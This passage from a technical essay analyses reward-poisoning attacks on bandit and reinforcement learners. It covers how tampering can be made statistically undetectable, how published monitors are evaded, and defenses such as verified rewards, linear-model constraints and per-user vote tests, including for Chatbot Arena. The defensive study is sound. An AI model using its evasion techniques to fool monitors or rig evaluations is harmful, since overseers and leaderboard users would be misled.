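When a site records each click as 1 and each non-click as 0, subtracting a constant from the rewards would reveal the attack, because values such as 0.5 or −0.5 are impossible. But an attacker can do the same damage by reporting some clicks as non-clicks, which keeps every reward at 0 or 1.

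Suppose article A has a true click rate of 5% and article B has one of 4%. If the attacker hides each of A's clicks with probability 0.4, independently of everything else, A's recorded rewards are still independent zeros and ones, but their click rate is now 3%, below B's. The attacker changes an average of only two visits in every hundred. The resulting record is statistically identical to that of an unmanipulated article with a 3% click rate, or to what a logging fault would produce if it lost 40% of A's clicks at random.

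The independence matters because hiding every second click instead would make the gaps between recorded clicks too regular. A would have a recorded rate of 2.5%, and its averages would still agree with one another. The gaps would average 40 visits, as they would for an honest article with that rate, but their standard deviation would be about 28 visits instead of 39. A test on the gaps could detect this after enough clicks, while a test that only compares averages would usually miss it.

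*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) uses the same kind of random hiding to prove a stronger result. The paper studies teams of learners that share data, but the step relevant here applies equally to a single learner. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with two arms. In one, the first arm succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ and the second with probability $\tfrac12$. In the other, these probabilities are swapped. In both worlds, the attacker hides just enough of the better arm's successes to lower its recorded success rate to $\tfrac12$.

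The learner then has the same record in either world, and it would also have that record if the two arms were equal and no rewards had been altered. It therefore cannot identify the better arm, even if it is told that an attack is under way. If the two worlds are equally likely, any learner makes half its pulls on the worse arm on average. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, it loses an average of 500 successes. The attacker also alters an average of 500 rewards, because it changes a tenth of those from the better arm.

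Shi uses this step to derive a lower bound on regret when the attacker has a limited budget. That part of the proof seems to understate how much of the budget the attacker is expected to use, by a factor of up to the number of learners. The argument that the records are identical does not depend on a budget, so the apparent mistake does not affect it.

### What clean early data add

This argument does not apply to case 1, because an untampered stationary arm has a single mean, which cannot account for 100 rewards around 0.8 followed by a series around 0.3. The scan over every split measures this misfit with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For $s$ clean pulls followed by $m$ pulls lowered by $d$, this statistic is $\frac{s\,m}{s+m}\cdot\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$ without noise. At the 26th tampered pull in case 1 it is 258, so two means make the record about $10^{112}$ times as likely as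 one mean does. In case 2 there are no clean pulls, so $s = 0$ and the expression is zero for every $m$. The attacker subtracts the same amount from each tampered reward in both cases, so the tampering is easier to detect in case 1 only because A produced 100 rewards before it began.

The timing of an attack therefore matters as much as its size. The table below shows how two of the earlier tests respond to several patterns of tampering with A. The second to fourth rows ignore noise. The window test compares the two halves of the newest 104 pulls.

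| How the attacker lowers A's rewards | Running-average test | Half-window test |
|---|---|---|
| By 0.5 from the first pull (case 2) | Alarms no more often than on clean data | No check of A in 10,000 rounds, since A gets only about 21 pulls |
| By 0.5 after 100 clean pulls (case 1) | Alarm at the 26th altered reward | Alarm at the 13th altered reward |
| By a further 0.001 at each pull after 100 clean ones | Alarm after about 240 altered rewards | Usually no alarm |
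| By 0.8 at every other pull after 100 clean ones | Alarm at the 17th altered reward | Alarm at the 9th altered reward |
| By 0.8 at a random half of all pulls, from the first one | Alarm eventually in at least 81% of long runs | About a 13% chance of an alarm at any one check |

Tests on averages can still detect intermittent tampering. The attacker has to lower A's mean by more than A's lead of 0.3, so skipping half the pulls requires larger changes on the others. In the fourth row, the alarms come after slightly more pulls than in case 1 but fewer altered rewards.

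The last row shows that stationary-looking tampering can still cause alarms. Each observed reward there is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, but the rewards cluster around 0.8 and 0, so their standard deviation is 0.41 rather than the 0.1 the learner assumed. A's first reward is usually about 0.4 from its long-run average, which is more than the running-average test allows. Tampering escapes every test only if the learner would accept the false distribution as honest, which requires the right spread and shape as well as a steady mean. Constant shifts of normal rewards and random hiding of clicks both meet that condition.

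### What Wang and colleagues proved about undetected attacks

Wang and colleagues followed their running-average test with an attack designed to evade it. They call an attack stealthy if the test detects it with probability at most $\delta$, whatever the arms' true distributions. The test's false-alarm probability must also be at most $\delta$.

For most arms the attack subtracts a fixed amount from every reward. The test compares running averages of the same arm at different times, and a fixed amount cancels when we subtract one average from another. If $\alpha_i$ is the amount for arm $i$, and $\hat\mu^0_{i,n}$ is the average its genuine rewards would have had after $n$ pulls, then

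$$\hat\mu_{i,n} - \hat\mu_{i,n'} = (\hat\mu^0_{i,n} - \alpha_i) - (\hat\mu^0_{i,n'} - \alpha_i) = \hat\mu^0_{i,n} - \hat\mu^0_{i,n'}.$$

So the test raises an alarm on these arms exactly when it would have on clean data. This is the main step in the paper's Lemma 5.

The attack treats the first arm the learner pulls differently from the others, leaving its first reward unchanged and then keeping its running average as low as the test permits. Whether this is low enough depends on the first reward $r_1$. If $r_1$ exceeds the target's true mean $\mu_B$ by more than $\beta(1)$, Lemma 3 applies, and an undetected attacker cannot succeed with only small total changes to the rewards. If $r_1$ is below that boundary, Wang and colleagues prove that their attack succeeds with high probability against both UCB1 and epsilon-greedy, with total changes to the rewards that grow only logarithmically with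 $T$.

The theorem describes very long runs, and near the boundary it promises the attacker little. Let $g = \mu_B + \beta(1) - r_1$ be the distance by which the first reward falls short. Against UCB1, the theorem's proof limits further pulls of the first arm to about

$$\frac{9\sigma^2 \ln T}{g^2}.$$

In the two-arm example the boundary is at 0.812, and A's first reward falls below it in about 55% of runs. If that reward is 0.7, A gets at most 66 pulls in 10,000 rounds. If it is 0.8, a typical value, the limit is about 5,400, so the theorem guarantees B only slightly less than half of the pulls.

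Wang and colleagues report that the monitor did not detect this attack in their simulations and that the learner ran to the end. They set the true gap between the first arm and the target to 0.5, 1 and 2 times $\beta(1)$. With ten arms and normal noise, the first reward would fall on the attacker's side of the boundary in about 96%, 50% and 0.02% of runs respectively. They plot the number of target pulls but do not give exact values.

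Passing the running-average test is much weaker than being undetectable. In the two-arm example, the attack as described would make A's second reward about 1.1 lower than its first. That is a drop of eight standard errors, and the alarm threshold for directly comparing old and new averages is only 3.5 at that point. The attack also sets A's later averages to exact values, which removes the noise from A's rewards, and a test on their spread would detect this. The construction also has a small error, because it puts the average exactly on the edge of the permitted range, where the published rule raises an alarm. A slightly smaller reduction would avoid this.

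A defender who runs several different tests would catch this attack. But a single clean reward is a weak baseline, so the steady drop of 0.31 that escaped the running-average test also escapes the likelihood ratio scan. Ignoring noise, the scan's statistic never exceeds about 4.8, however long the attack lasts, while the alarm threshold is always above 8.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a high first reward, which protects UCB1, similarly protects learners whose regret stays low whenever the arms' averages stay close to their true means. For these learners, the first reward must exceed the target's mean by $2\beta(1)$ instead of $\beta(1)$. Learners in general do not have this protection. Wang and colleagues constructed one that has logarithmic regret on clean data but switches to a chosen arm when it receives certain exact reward values. An attacker who supplies those values succeeds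 whatever the true means are, and passes the test with high probability. Nobody would design such a learner for ordinary use, but it proves that low regret on clean data does not by itself guarantee that a monitor will protect the learner.

### Who controls the first reward

In Wang and colleagues' model, the attacker can alter every reward before the learner receives it. The $r_1$ in Lemma 3 is the observed reward, after any alteration, so which side of $\mu_B + \beta(1)$ it falls on need not be left to luck. Wang and colleagues describe the first reward as "out of anyone's control", but the attack on the artificial learner described above begins by replacing it.

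The lemma still holds for any undetected record in which the observed first reward is high, but an attacker who is present from the start can make that reward low. In the earlier example with ten arms, the first reward exceeded the target's mean by 0.72, and lowering that one reward by a little more than 0.36 removes the protection. If the attacker then lowers the arm's later rewards by a constant amount large enough to put its mean below the target's, we have case 2 again, and no test on the rewards can detect the attack.

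The attacker still faces a problem at the learner's first pull. The learner has not yet tried the target arm, so an attacker without advance knowledge has no rewards from which to estimate the gap between the pulled arm and the target. This is less of a problem for the other arms, because the attacker has seen at least one genuine reward by the time it must choose how much to reduce their rewards.

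An attacker who underestimates the reduction needed can be detected when it corrects the mistake. Suppose it lowers A's rewards by only 0.25 from the first pull. A then appears to have a mean of 0.55, still above B's 0.5, so the attack fails unless the attacker lowers A's rewards further. If it lowers them by another 0.25 after 100 pulls, the likelihood ratio scan would raise an alarm at about the fourth pull after the change. The scan can detect this change even though the first 100 rewards were false, because it only requires them to be consistent.

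Overestimating the gap hurts the attacker very little in this model. If it lowers A by 1.0 instead of 0.5, A looks so poor that the learner pulls it about twice in 10,000 rounds instead of 21 times, and the alterations total about 2 instead of 10. An attacker that knows only a rough upper limit on the gap can therefore do as well as one that knows it exactly. Not knowing the gaps seriously hinders an attacker only when the size of the alterations is limited or an extremely poor arm would raise suspicion. A site's editors might well wonder about an article with no clicks in thousands of visits, but they would be relying on their knowledge of normal click rates.

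The guarantee is far more dependable against an attacker who arrives late. If the learner collected A's first hundred rewards before anyone could tamper with them, the attacker cannot change them later, and the margin they provide does not depend on what the attacker knows.

### Degrees of detectability

Attacks between case 1 and case 2 leave a statistical trace that is not obvious. Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to approximate detection delay, measures the strength of that trace.

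Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use it to limit the performance of any possible test. They study attackers who alter what a trained agent observes, such as the position of a pole that it has to balance. Let $\alpha$ be a test's false alarm rate and $\beta$ its probability of missing an attack, so that its power is $1-\beta$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the interval radius $\beta(n)$.) If $P_0$ is the distribution of clean data and $P_1$ that of tampered data, then

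$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_1).$$

When the divergence is zero, the inequality implies $1-\beta = \alpha$, so the power equals the false alarm rate, as in case 2. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both error probabilities are then one half, which is the special case of a monitor that tosses a fair coin.

Poisoning that causes only a small divergence can still sometimes be detected. Suppose the learner knows A's clean mean exactly, an attacker lowers the rewards by 0.02, and the test has a 5% false alarm rate. Each tampered pull adds 0.02 to the divergence. After ten pulls, the inequality limits the test's power to about 30%, and the best possible test achieves 16%. After a hundred pulls, the limit is about 90% and the best test achieves 64%.

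These figures assume that the learner knows the clean mean. Otherwise, it has to compare its record with every honest world it considers possible, and the closest one limits what it can detect. In case 2, each observed reward from A has a divergence of 12.5 from the honest world in which A's mean is 0.8, but zero from the one in which A's mean is 0.3. The learner cannot rule out the second world, so the large divergence from the first does not help it detect the poisoning.

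Franzmeyer and colleagues let the agent sample the clean environment before the attack, an advantage the bandit learner lacks. Their attackers must match those particular data instead of any plausible honest world, which reduces the damage they can do. In one small example, the world is in one of two states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds, and the agent must act on the state it observes. An attacker that always misreports the state reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0, but it also swaps how often the agent observes each state. An attacker that always misreports the rarer state and misreports the more common one half the time leaves those frequencies unchanged, and the agent's expected reward is 1/6.

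In four simulated control tasks, the researchers gave the agent a cumulative sum detector with a 3% false alarm rate. It detected conventional attacks nearly every time but rarely detected those designed to keep the divergence small. They had adjusted the low-divergence attacks to the detector's sensitivity in each task, so we cannot tell from these results how a different detector would have done. In a separate study, ten people watched videos of two of the tasks and judged attacked and clean ones suspicious at similar rates, but the sample was too small to establish that the rates are equal.

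*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) measures detectability by delay instead. The attacker replaces the actions that an agent sends to the system it controls. In the earlier formula for delay, the information rate $I$, which is the average divergence per step between the attacked system and the clean one, replaces $D$. When the required time between false alarms is very long, no test can achieve a shorter delay than this formula gives, and a cumulative sum test that knows both distributions achieves it.

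Some researchers argue that limiting the size of each alteration is a poor way to make an attack hard to detect, because it ignores how the system behaves and which test the defender runs. In a simulated warehouse where the agent decides how much stock to order, they compared an attack that limited the size of its alterations with one that limited the information rate. The two did similar damage, but the second took roughly three times as long to detect.

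Neither study tested altered rewards in a bandit, but the earlier delays for shifts of 0.3 and 0.02 show how much protection a clean history gives. If clean rewards have already established a reliable average, an attacker who erases A's lead of 0.3 risks an alarm within a few pulls, but erasing a lead of 0.02 could go unnoticed for hundreds of pulls.

### What a constant alteration costs the attacker

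An attacker who wants the rewards to look stationary has to start before the learner has any genuine ones, and then cannot stop. Suppose the attacker in case 2 loses access after A's 21st pull. The next reward from A is about 0.8, and the likelihood ratio scan raises an alarm at once, while the running-average test takes 13 pulls with genuine rewards. The genuine rewards look anomalous because the false ones have become the baseline. A test on the rewards can detect the change but cannot identify whether the false rewards came before or after it. The alarm may also come late, because a learner that has been avoiding A may not pull it again for thousands of rounds.

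The attacker also gives up the chance to respond to what the learner does. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares attacks with and without this ability in reinforcement learning, which extends the bandit problem to settings where actions also move the learner between states, as moves do in a board game. A non-adaptive attack always alters the reward for a given action in a given state in the same way, while an adaptive attack takes account of what the learner has learned so far. The paper shows that, under mild conditions, adaptive attacks can impose the attacker's chosen behaviour in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, whereas non-adaptive attacks can need exponentially many.

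That puts an attacker who keeps the rewards stationary at a disadvantage when the learner must explore many states. An ordinary bandit has only one state, and the learner tries every arm within the first few rounds. In case 2, a fixed reduction of 0.5 steers the learner towards B almost immediately, and the attacker never needs to adjust it.

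## Evidence from outside the reward stream

No test on the rewards can detect the manipulation in Case 2, because everything the learner knows about arm A has passed through the attacker. To rule out the possibility that the rewards are unmanipulated and A's mean is 0.3, the learner needs information that the attacker did not supply and cannot imitate. This could be a few rewards checked through another channel, a known relation between the arms, a more accurate model of the environment than the attacker's, or a record of who supplied each reward.

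### Verified rewards

A verified reward is one the learner checks through a channel the attacker cannot alter. For example, a news site could keep a second click log on a separate system and consult it only occasionally because each check takes time or money.

In case 2, A's verified rewards average 0.8 and its reported rewards average 0.3. A monitor can put an interval of radius $\beta(n)$ around each average, as in the running-average test, and raise an alarm when the two intervals do not overlap. If we ignore noise, two verified and two reported rewards are not quite enough to trigger the alarm, because $\beta(2)$ is slightly over 0.250, which is half the gap between the averages. Three of each are enough, because the radius falls to 0.217, which puts the bottom of the verified interval at 0.583 and the top of the reported one at 0.517.

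Each arm now has two records, so keeping the 5% limit on false alarms requires $N = 4$ instead of $N = 2$ in the formula for $\beta$. The radius after three rewards becomes 0.228. Without noise, three verified and three reported rewards are still enough to trigger an alarm. With noise, the chance of an alarm is about 71% with three of each and 98% with five of each. If few rewards can be verified, one verified reward and seven reported ones are also enough without noise.

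Small shifts take more checks to detect. In the earlier example of hidden clicks, where an article's recorded click rate is 3% instead of 5%, a single comparison of averages at the 5% significance level needs about 2,500 verified and 2,500 reported visits for a 95% chance of detection. Auditing visits that the site has already recorded takes far fewer checks, because the auditor can compare the true and reported results of the same visit. Each audit has a 2% chance of finding a hidden click, so 150 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The attacker must not be able to predict which visits the site will audit, or it could report those correctly.

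Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, use verified rewards to learn the right arm during an attack, without trying to detect it. Their algorithm, Secure-UCB, assumes rewards between 0 and 1. It verifies the first pull of every arm and afterwards chooses the arm with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{400 \ln T}{N_i}},$$

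where $\hat\mu_i$ and $N_i$ now count verified rewards only. To decide when it can stop verifying, the learner estimates the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. It takes the arm $a$ whose average has the highest lower limit, and the arm $b$ with the highest upper limit among the rest, and computes

$$\hat\Delta = \max\left\{0,\ \hat\mu_a - \sqrt{\frac{3\ln T}{N_a}} - \hat\mu_b - \sqrt{\frac{3\ln T}{N_b}}\right\}.$$

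The learner verifies the chosen arm's reward as long as $N_i \le 1200 \ln T / \hat\Delta^2$. While the two intervals overlap, $\hat\Delta$ is zero and the learner verifies every reward. Once an arm passes the limit, the learner ignores its reported reward and updates nothing.

The proof shows that, with high probability, only the best arm ever passes the limit. An inferior arm with gap $\Delta_i$ collects at most about $900 \ln T/\Delta_i^2$ verified rewards before its score falls behind, and the cautious estimate $\hat\Delta$ keeps the limit above that number. Unverified pulls do not change the scores, so once the best arm passes the limit, the learner keeps choosing it for the rest of the run. Rangi and colleagues prove that, regardless of how much the attacker alters the rewards, the expected number of verifications is of order $\sum_i \ln T/\Delta_i^2$ and the expected regret is of order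 $\sum_i \ln T/\Delta_i$, with both sums over the inferior arms.

The constants are large. If we apply the rule to the two-arm example and ignore noise, the learner would verify every reward in a run of 10,000 rounds. It would stop verifying before the end only in runs longer than about 270,000 rounds, and in a run of ten million it would verify about 344,000 rewards. Much of this verification is needed because we assume only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

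Rangi and colleagues also describe a simpler method, Secure-ETC, which verifies every pull until it has identified the best arm and then commits to that arm. Given $\sigma = 0.1$, a version using the radius $\beta(n)$ could separate A from B after 15 verified rewards from each, with an error probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

The number of verifications needed to keep regret logarithmic has to grow with $\ln T$. If the attacker replaces every unverified reward with zero, those rewards carry no information about the arms. After $V$ verified rewards, the learner's probability of choosing a wrong arm is still at least about $e^{-DV}$, where $D$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how much one verified reward can reveal. For regret to stay logarithmic over $T$ rounds, this probability has to fall nearly to $1/T$, which takes about $\ln T/D$ verifications. With half as many, the probability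 is still about $1/\sqrt T$, and the wrong choices add up to about $\sqrt T$. Detection takes fewer verifications than recovery because it only has to establish that two records disagree, so the three checks that expose case 2 are enough for a run of any length.

The result is more pessimistic when the learner has a fixed budget of $B$ verifications. Rangi and colleagues prove that if the attacker can alter every unverified reward, then for some set of $K$ arms the regret is at least a constant times $T\sqrt{K/B}$. Their construction resembles Shi's in that one arm's success rate is higher than the others' by $\Delta$, and the attacker hides the difference in the unverified rewards. When $\Delta$ is about $\tfrac14\sqrt{K/B}$, which is 0.035 for two arms and 100 verifications, the budget is too small to find the better arm. The logarithmic bound avoids this problem because it assumes the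 gaps are fixed and lets the learner keep verifying until it can detect them.

Secure-UCB raises no alarm, and it discards reported rewards, so it would not detect an attack. A defender could record those rewards separately and compare them with the verified ones. The record would contain only rewards from the arm the learner settled on, because Secure-UCB verifies every pull of the other arms.

All of this requires a second channel that the attacker cannot alter. If the attacker lowers A's verified rewards by 0.5 as well, the two records agree and the learner is back in case 2. Secure-UCB would then settle on B and never pull A again, even if the attacker left, whereas an ordinary UCB learner would return to A occasionally and receive genuine rewards. The two channels must also measure the same thing. If the second log counts double clicks twice, for example, the records will disagree even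 without tampering.

### Known relations between arms

In a linear bandit, unlike the settings discussed so far, one arm's rewards give information about another's. Each arm $a$ has a known list of features $x_a$, such as an article's topic and length, and its mean reward is $x_a^\top\theta^*$, where the unknown parameter $\theta^*$ is the same for every arm. An attacker who lowers one arm's rewards therefore also changes the learner's estimates of the other arms' mean rewards.

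Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, asked which arms an attacker can promote with alterations whose total grows more slowly than $T$. Such an attacker must leave the target arm's rewards almost untouched, because the learner pulls that arm in nearly every round. Their example has three arms with two features each and a true parameter of $(1, 1)$. The table gives the true means and the means in two false worlds, worked out here for comparison.

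| Arm | Features | True mean | False mean, promoting arm 3 | False mean, promoting arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 0.3 | −1 |
| 2 | $(1, 2)$ | 3 | 0.2 | −2 |
| 3 | $(-1, 2)$ | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Suppose the attacker wants the learner to choose arm 1. That arm's rewards stay at 1, so the learner correctly estimates the second number in the parameter as 1, and the attacker could distort only the estimate of the first. If the estimated parameter is $(\alpha, 1)$, the estimated mean rewards are $2 + \alpha$ for arm 2 and $2 - \alpha$ for arm 3. At least one of these is 2 or more for any $\alpha$, so arm 1 never looks best. Without arm 3, the attack would work, because a false estimate of $(-2, 1)$ lowers arm 2's estimated mean to 0.

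In general, write $\tilde x$ for the target's features and look for a false parameter $\tilde\theta$ and a margin $\eta$ with

$$\tilde x^\top\tilde\theta = \tilde x^\top\theta^*, \qquad \tilde x^\top\tilde\theta \ \ge\ x_a^\top\tilde\theta + \eta \ \text{ for every other arm } a, \qquad \|\tilde\theta\| \le 1.$$

The first condition leaves the target's mean unchanged, the second makes the target the best arm, and the third keeps the parameter within the range that the learner considers possible. Features and parameters are scaled to have length at most 1. Wang, Xu and Wang prove that an attack whose total change to the rewards grows more slowly than $T$ can succeed against every learner whose regret also grows more slowly than $T$, if and only if the largest possible $\eta$ is positive. Standard optimisation software can check whether it is.

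An ordinary bandit always meets the condition because its arms share no features. This is equivalent to giving arm A the features $(1, 0)$ and arm B the features $(0, 1)$. The true parameter in the two-arm example is then $(0.8, 0.5)$, and case 2 replaces it with $(0.3, 0.5)$.

The theorem limits what a small amount of tampering can achieve, but it doesn't provide a way to detect tampering. Where the condition holds, the attacker can make the rewards look like those of an untampered linear bandit with the parameter $\tilde\theta$, and the argument from case 2 applies again. The protection also covers only some target arms. In the table, an attacker who can't promote arm 1 can still promote arm 3, which is equally bad for the learner, by imitating the parameter $(-0.4, 0.3)$.

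An attacker with a larger budget can produce the values in the last column of the table, which also fit a linear model, with parameter $(0, -1)$, and make arm 1 the best arm. This requires lowering arm 1's reward by 2 in nearly every round. If rewards can't be negative, as with clicks, even an unlimited budget is not enough to make arm 1 the best arm in a consistent linear model, because the means of arms 2 and 3 must add up to four times that of arm 1.

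A monitor could test that last relation. Suppose a careless attacker leaves arm 1 alone and lowers the means of arms 2 and 3 to 0.5 each by subtracting a constant from each arm's rewards. Every arm's rewards still look stationary, but the means of arms 2 and 3 now add up to 1 instead of 4. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and ten pulls of each arm, that discrepancy is about 22 standard errors. This check follows from the linear model and is not part of the work by Wang, Xu and Wang. An attacker who knows the features can pass it by making all the arms' rewards fit the same false parameter.

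The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot edit the features and real rewards are linear in them. When the linear model fits badly, a consistency check would raise false alarms. The learner must also use the features. The proof relies on LinUCB, a standard algorithm that estimates the shared parameter, and a learner that treated the three arms as unrelated would have no protection.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to linear Markov decision processes. These are reinforcement learning problems in which the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another are linear in known features. The attacker's target is now a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state.

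The extended condition is that false reward parameters exist that leave the policy's own rewards unchanged while giving its action the highest long-run value in every state it visits. If no such parameters exist with a positive margin, a successful attack needs alterations that grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no defences. When each episode has one step, the condition reduces to the one for linear bandits.

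The researchers also fitted linear approximations to simulated reinforcement learning tasks and tested whether the condition predicted how hard the tasks were to poison. They report marked differences between the tasks classed as robust and those classed as vulnerable. However, they caution that the guarantee applies to the linear approximation and may not hold for the original task.

### A better model than the attacker's

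An attacker who has to invent data can get details wrong. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an intruder who cuts an agent off from the physical system it controls. The intruder first watches the system to learn a model of how it moves from one state to the next. It then takes over the system and sends the agent invented states drawn from that model.

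The agent has no explicit model of the system, but it has learned from clean experience how valuable each action is in each state. Its estimate $\hat Q(x,u)$ is the total reward it expects if it takes action $u$ in state $x$ and acts optimally from then on. A reward $k$ steps later is weighted by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. If the estimates were exact, the value of an action would equal its average immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state, a relation known as the Bellman equation.

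The test measures departures from that equation. After each step, it computes

$$d = \hat Q(x,u) - r - \gamma \hat V(x'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $x'$ is the next state and $\hat V(x')$ is the value of the best action there. It averages these deviations separately for each pair of state and action and leaves out pairs with too few visits. If no estimate in $\hat Q$ is wrong by more than $\bar\varepsilon$, then without an attack every average should settle within $(1+\gamma)\bar\varepsilon$ of zero. The monitor raises an alarm if any of them goes beyond that.

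When the intruder's model is wrong, the invented states shift the averages. Let $\Phi_{\min}$ be the smallest such shift over all pairs of state and action. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the test can guarantee detection without false alarms, with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow, exactly when

$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\bar\varepsilon.$$

They call this the information-advantage condition, because it requires the agent's errors to be small relative to the intruder's. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\bar\varepsilon = 0.1$, the alarm threshold is 0.14 and the smallest shift must exceed 0.28. The condition is strict because the agent's policy might visit only the pairs that the intruder models best. If the intruder reproduces even one pair perfectly, $\Phi_{\min}$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, although shifts at other pairs could still cause an alarm.

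An intruder who attacks in only half of the steps halves the shift, so the agent's estimates must be twice as accurate for the same guarantee. An intruder who observes for longer has a better model, so the agent's training time must grow in proportion to the intruder's observation time. The constant of proportionality grows like $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 400 times as large for $\gamma = 0.9$ as for $\gamma = 0.4$.

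The experiments used a small simulated random walk with 11 positions, three actions and $\gamma = 0.4$. In one demonstration, the agent trained for 5,000 steps and the intruder watched for 1,000. The largest deviation crossed the threshold only under attack. The researchers then ran 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of training and observation time. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was roughly a straight line, as the theory predicts. They have not yet extended the method to large or continuous problems.

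The attacker in case 2 is harder to catch because it alters real rewards and doesn't have to model anything. The agent in this work also has a clean training period, which the learner in case 2 lacks. A bandit has only one state, so the Bellman test reduces to comparing an arm's new average with a trusted old one. This comparison would detect case 1 if the learner had formed its estimates during the 100 clean pulls, but it would not detect case 2.

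The defender therefore has to trust the training period and the stated limit on the agent's errors. An attacker who was present during training can teach the agent values that fit the false world, so no deviation appears. Natural changes in the system after training also cause deviations, and Rani and Franceschetti leave detecting such drift to future work.

### Who supplied each reward

On a real site, rewards come from many accounts, devices and network addresses, and an arm's average pools them all. Suppose arm A is an advertisement with a true click rate of 5%, and the attacker's accounts make up a random 40% of its views and never click on it. A's recorded click rate is then a steady 3%, just as if the attacker had hidden 40% of its clicks. But the accounts now fall into two groups that behave differently. An honest account that sees the advertisement 90 times has only a 1% chance of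 never clicking, so a monitor that keeps separate totals for each account can test whether an account clicks too rarely.

A similar test exists for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The platform also relies on feedback from strangers, though it is not an ordinary bandit learner. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, in which an attacker needed 3,127 votes to raise the fifth-placed model to first.

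The study's test uses past votes to estimate the probability $\Pr(x_i)$ that an honest user would cast each vote. For a user with votes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it computes

$$T(x) = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \Pr(x_i),$$

which is large when the votes are unusual. It then simulates many honest users with the same number of votes and flags the real user if at most 1% of the simulated ones have a value as large. Because the calculation is separate for each user, it can work even if the attacker has been active at a constant rate since the first day.

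The test could identify attackers who always voted for their target and voted at random between other models, but attackers who followed the public ranking when their target was absent evaded it easily. The researchers' remedy was to add random noise to the scores on the public leaderboard. Anyone who copies that leaderboard votes according to the wrong ranking, and a likelihood ratio test can check whether the true or the published ranking better explains each user's votes. More noise made attackers easier to detect but put more models in the wrong place for honest readers.

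Most accounts also have too few votes to test. The 477,322 users in the data cast about 3.5 votes each on average. An attacker could spread 3,127 votes over roughly 900 accounts without exceeding that average. Testing every user at the 1% level would flag about 4,800 honest ones. The attacker may be easier to detect from abandoned prompts. Since the platform picks the models at random, the simulated attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts to cast its 3,127 votes, or about 66 per vote.

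Another obstacle is that honest people often disagree, as Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They asked four committed computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions on several criteria. The students' agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Removing everyone who disagreed with the majority would therefore remove many honest votes, and an attacker could hide by choosing questions on which preferences vary. Zhao and colleagues suggest that comparing users' overall rankings of the models may work better, because people tend to agree more on those than on individual answers.

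Such tests depend on knowing which votes come from the same person. Chatbot Arena compared each network address's votes with past ones, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a determined attacker can keep changing addresses. In October 2024 they used a program to submit votes to the live site despite its bot detection, choosing only ties to avoid distorting the results. Requiring a login makes each extra identity harder to get, and the 2025 study reports that the platform was adding one. The past votes must also be mostly honest. Otherwise the test treats the attacker's preferences as normal and may flag people who don't share them.

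Comparing sources also requires that the attacker control only some of them. The attacker in case 2 alters every reward from A, so grouping those rewards by account would give the same false mean of 0.3 for every account.

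## What an alarm shows and what the learner does next

When a test on the rewards raises an alarm, an arm's rewards are probably not independent draws from one fixed distribution, but the cause remains unknown. Besson and colleagues mention patients who adapt to a treatment, devices that join or leave a radio network, and items whose popularity follows trends. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, describe false rewards that arise without anyone trying to steer the learner. Some people click on advertisements to hide their real interests, and activity monitors can mistake vigorous arm movements for running. On Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, between 2% and 30% of participants give low-quality answers even after screening for fraud. Careless answers cause no alarm while their share stays steady, but can cause one when a new group of participants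 gives a larger share of them.

Because natural changes are common, most alarms may have nothing to do with an attack. Suppose that out of every 100 runs, 30 contain a natural change, one contains an attack and 69 contain neither. If a monitor detects 95% of changes of either kind and raises a false alarm in 5% of the remaining runs, it raises about 33 alarms, about 3% of which come from attacks. A better test would remove the false alarms, but it would still raise about 28 alarms for natural changes.

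### Signs that could separate an attack from an ordinary change

The pattern of changes across arms provides some evidence about the cause.

| Cause | Arms whose rewards shift | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Season or general loss of interest | All, in the same direction | Usually small |
| One article becomes stale | One, downwards | The article may lose its lead |
| Fault in a shared click log | All arms recorded there | Small if it affects them equally |
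| Fault in one article's tracking link | One, usually downwards | The article may lose its lead |
| Attack of the kind in cases 1 and 2 | Those that beat the target, downwards | The target takes the lead |

A monitor can check whether two arms have shifted equally by comparing the change in A's average with the change in B's. Suppose each arm has 100 old rewards and 10 new ones, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two changes then has a standard error of 0.047. If A alone falls by 0.5, as in case 1, the difference is almost 11 standard errors, which rules out an equal drop in both arms. For click rates, comparing ratios may be better, because a quiet season is more likely to halve every rate than to subtract the same amount from each.

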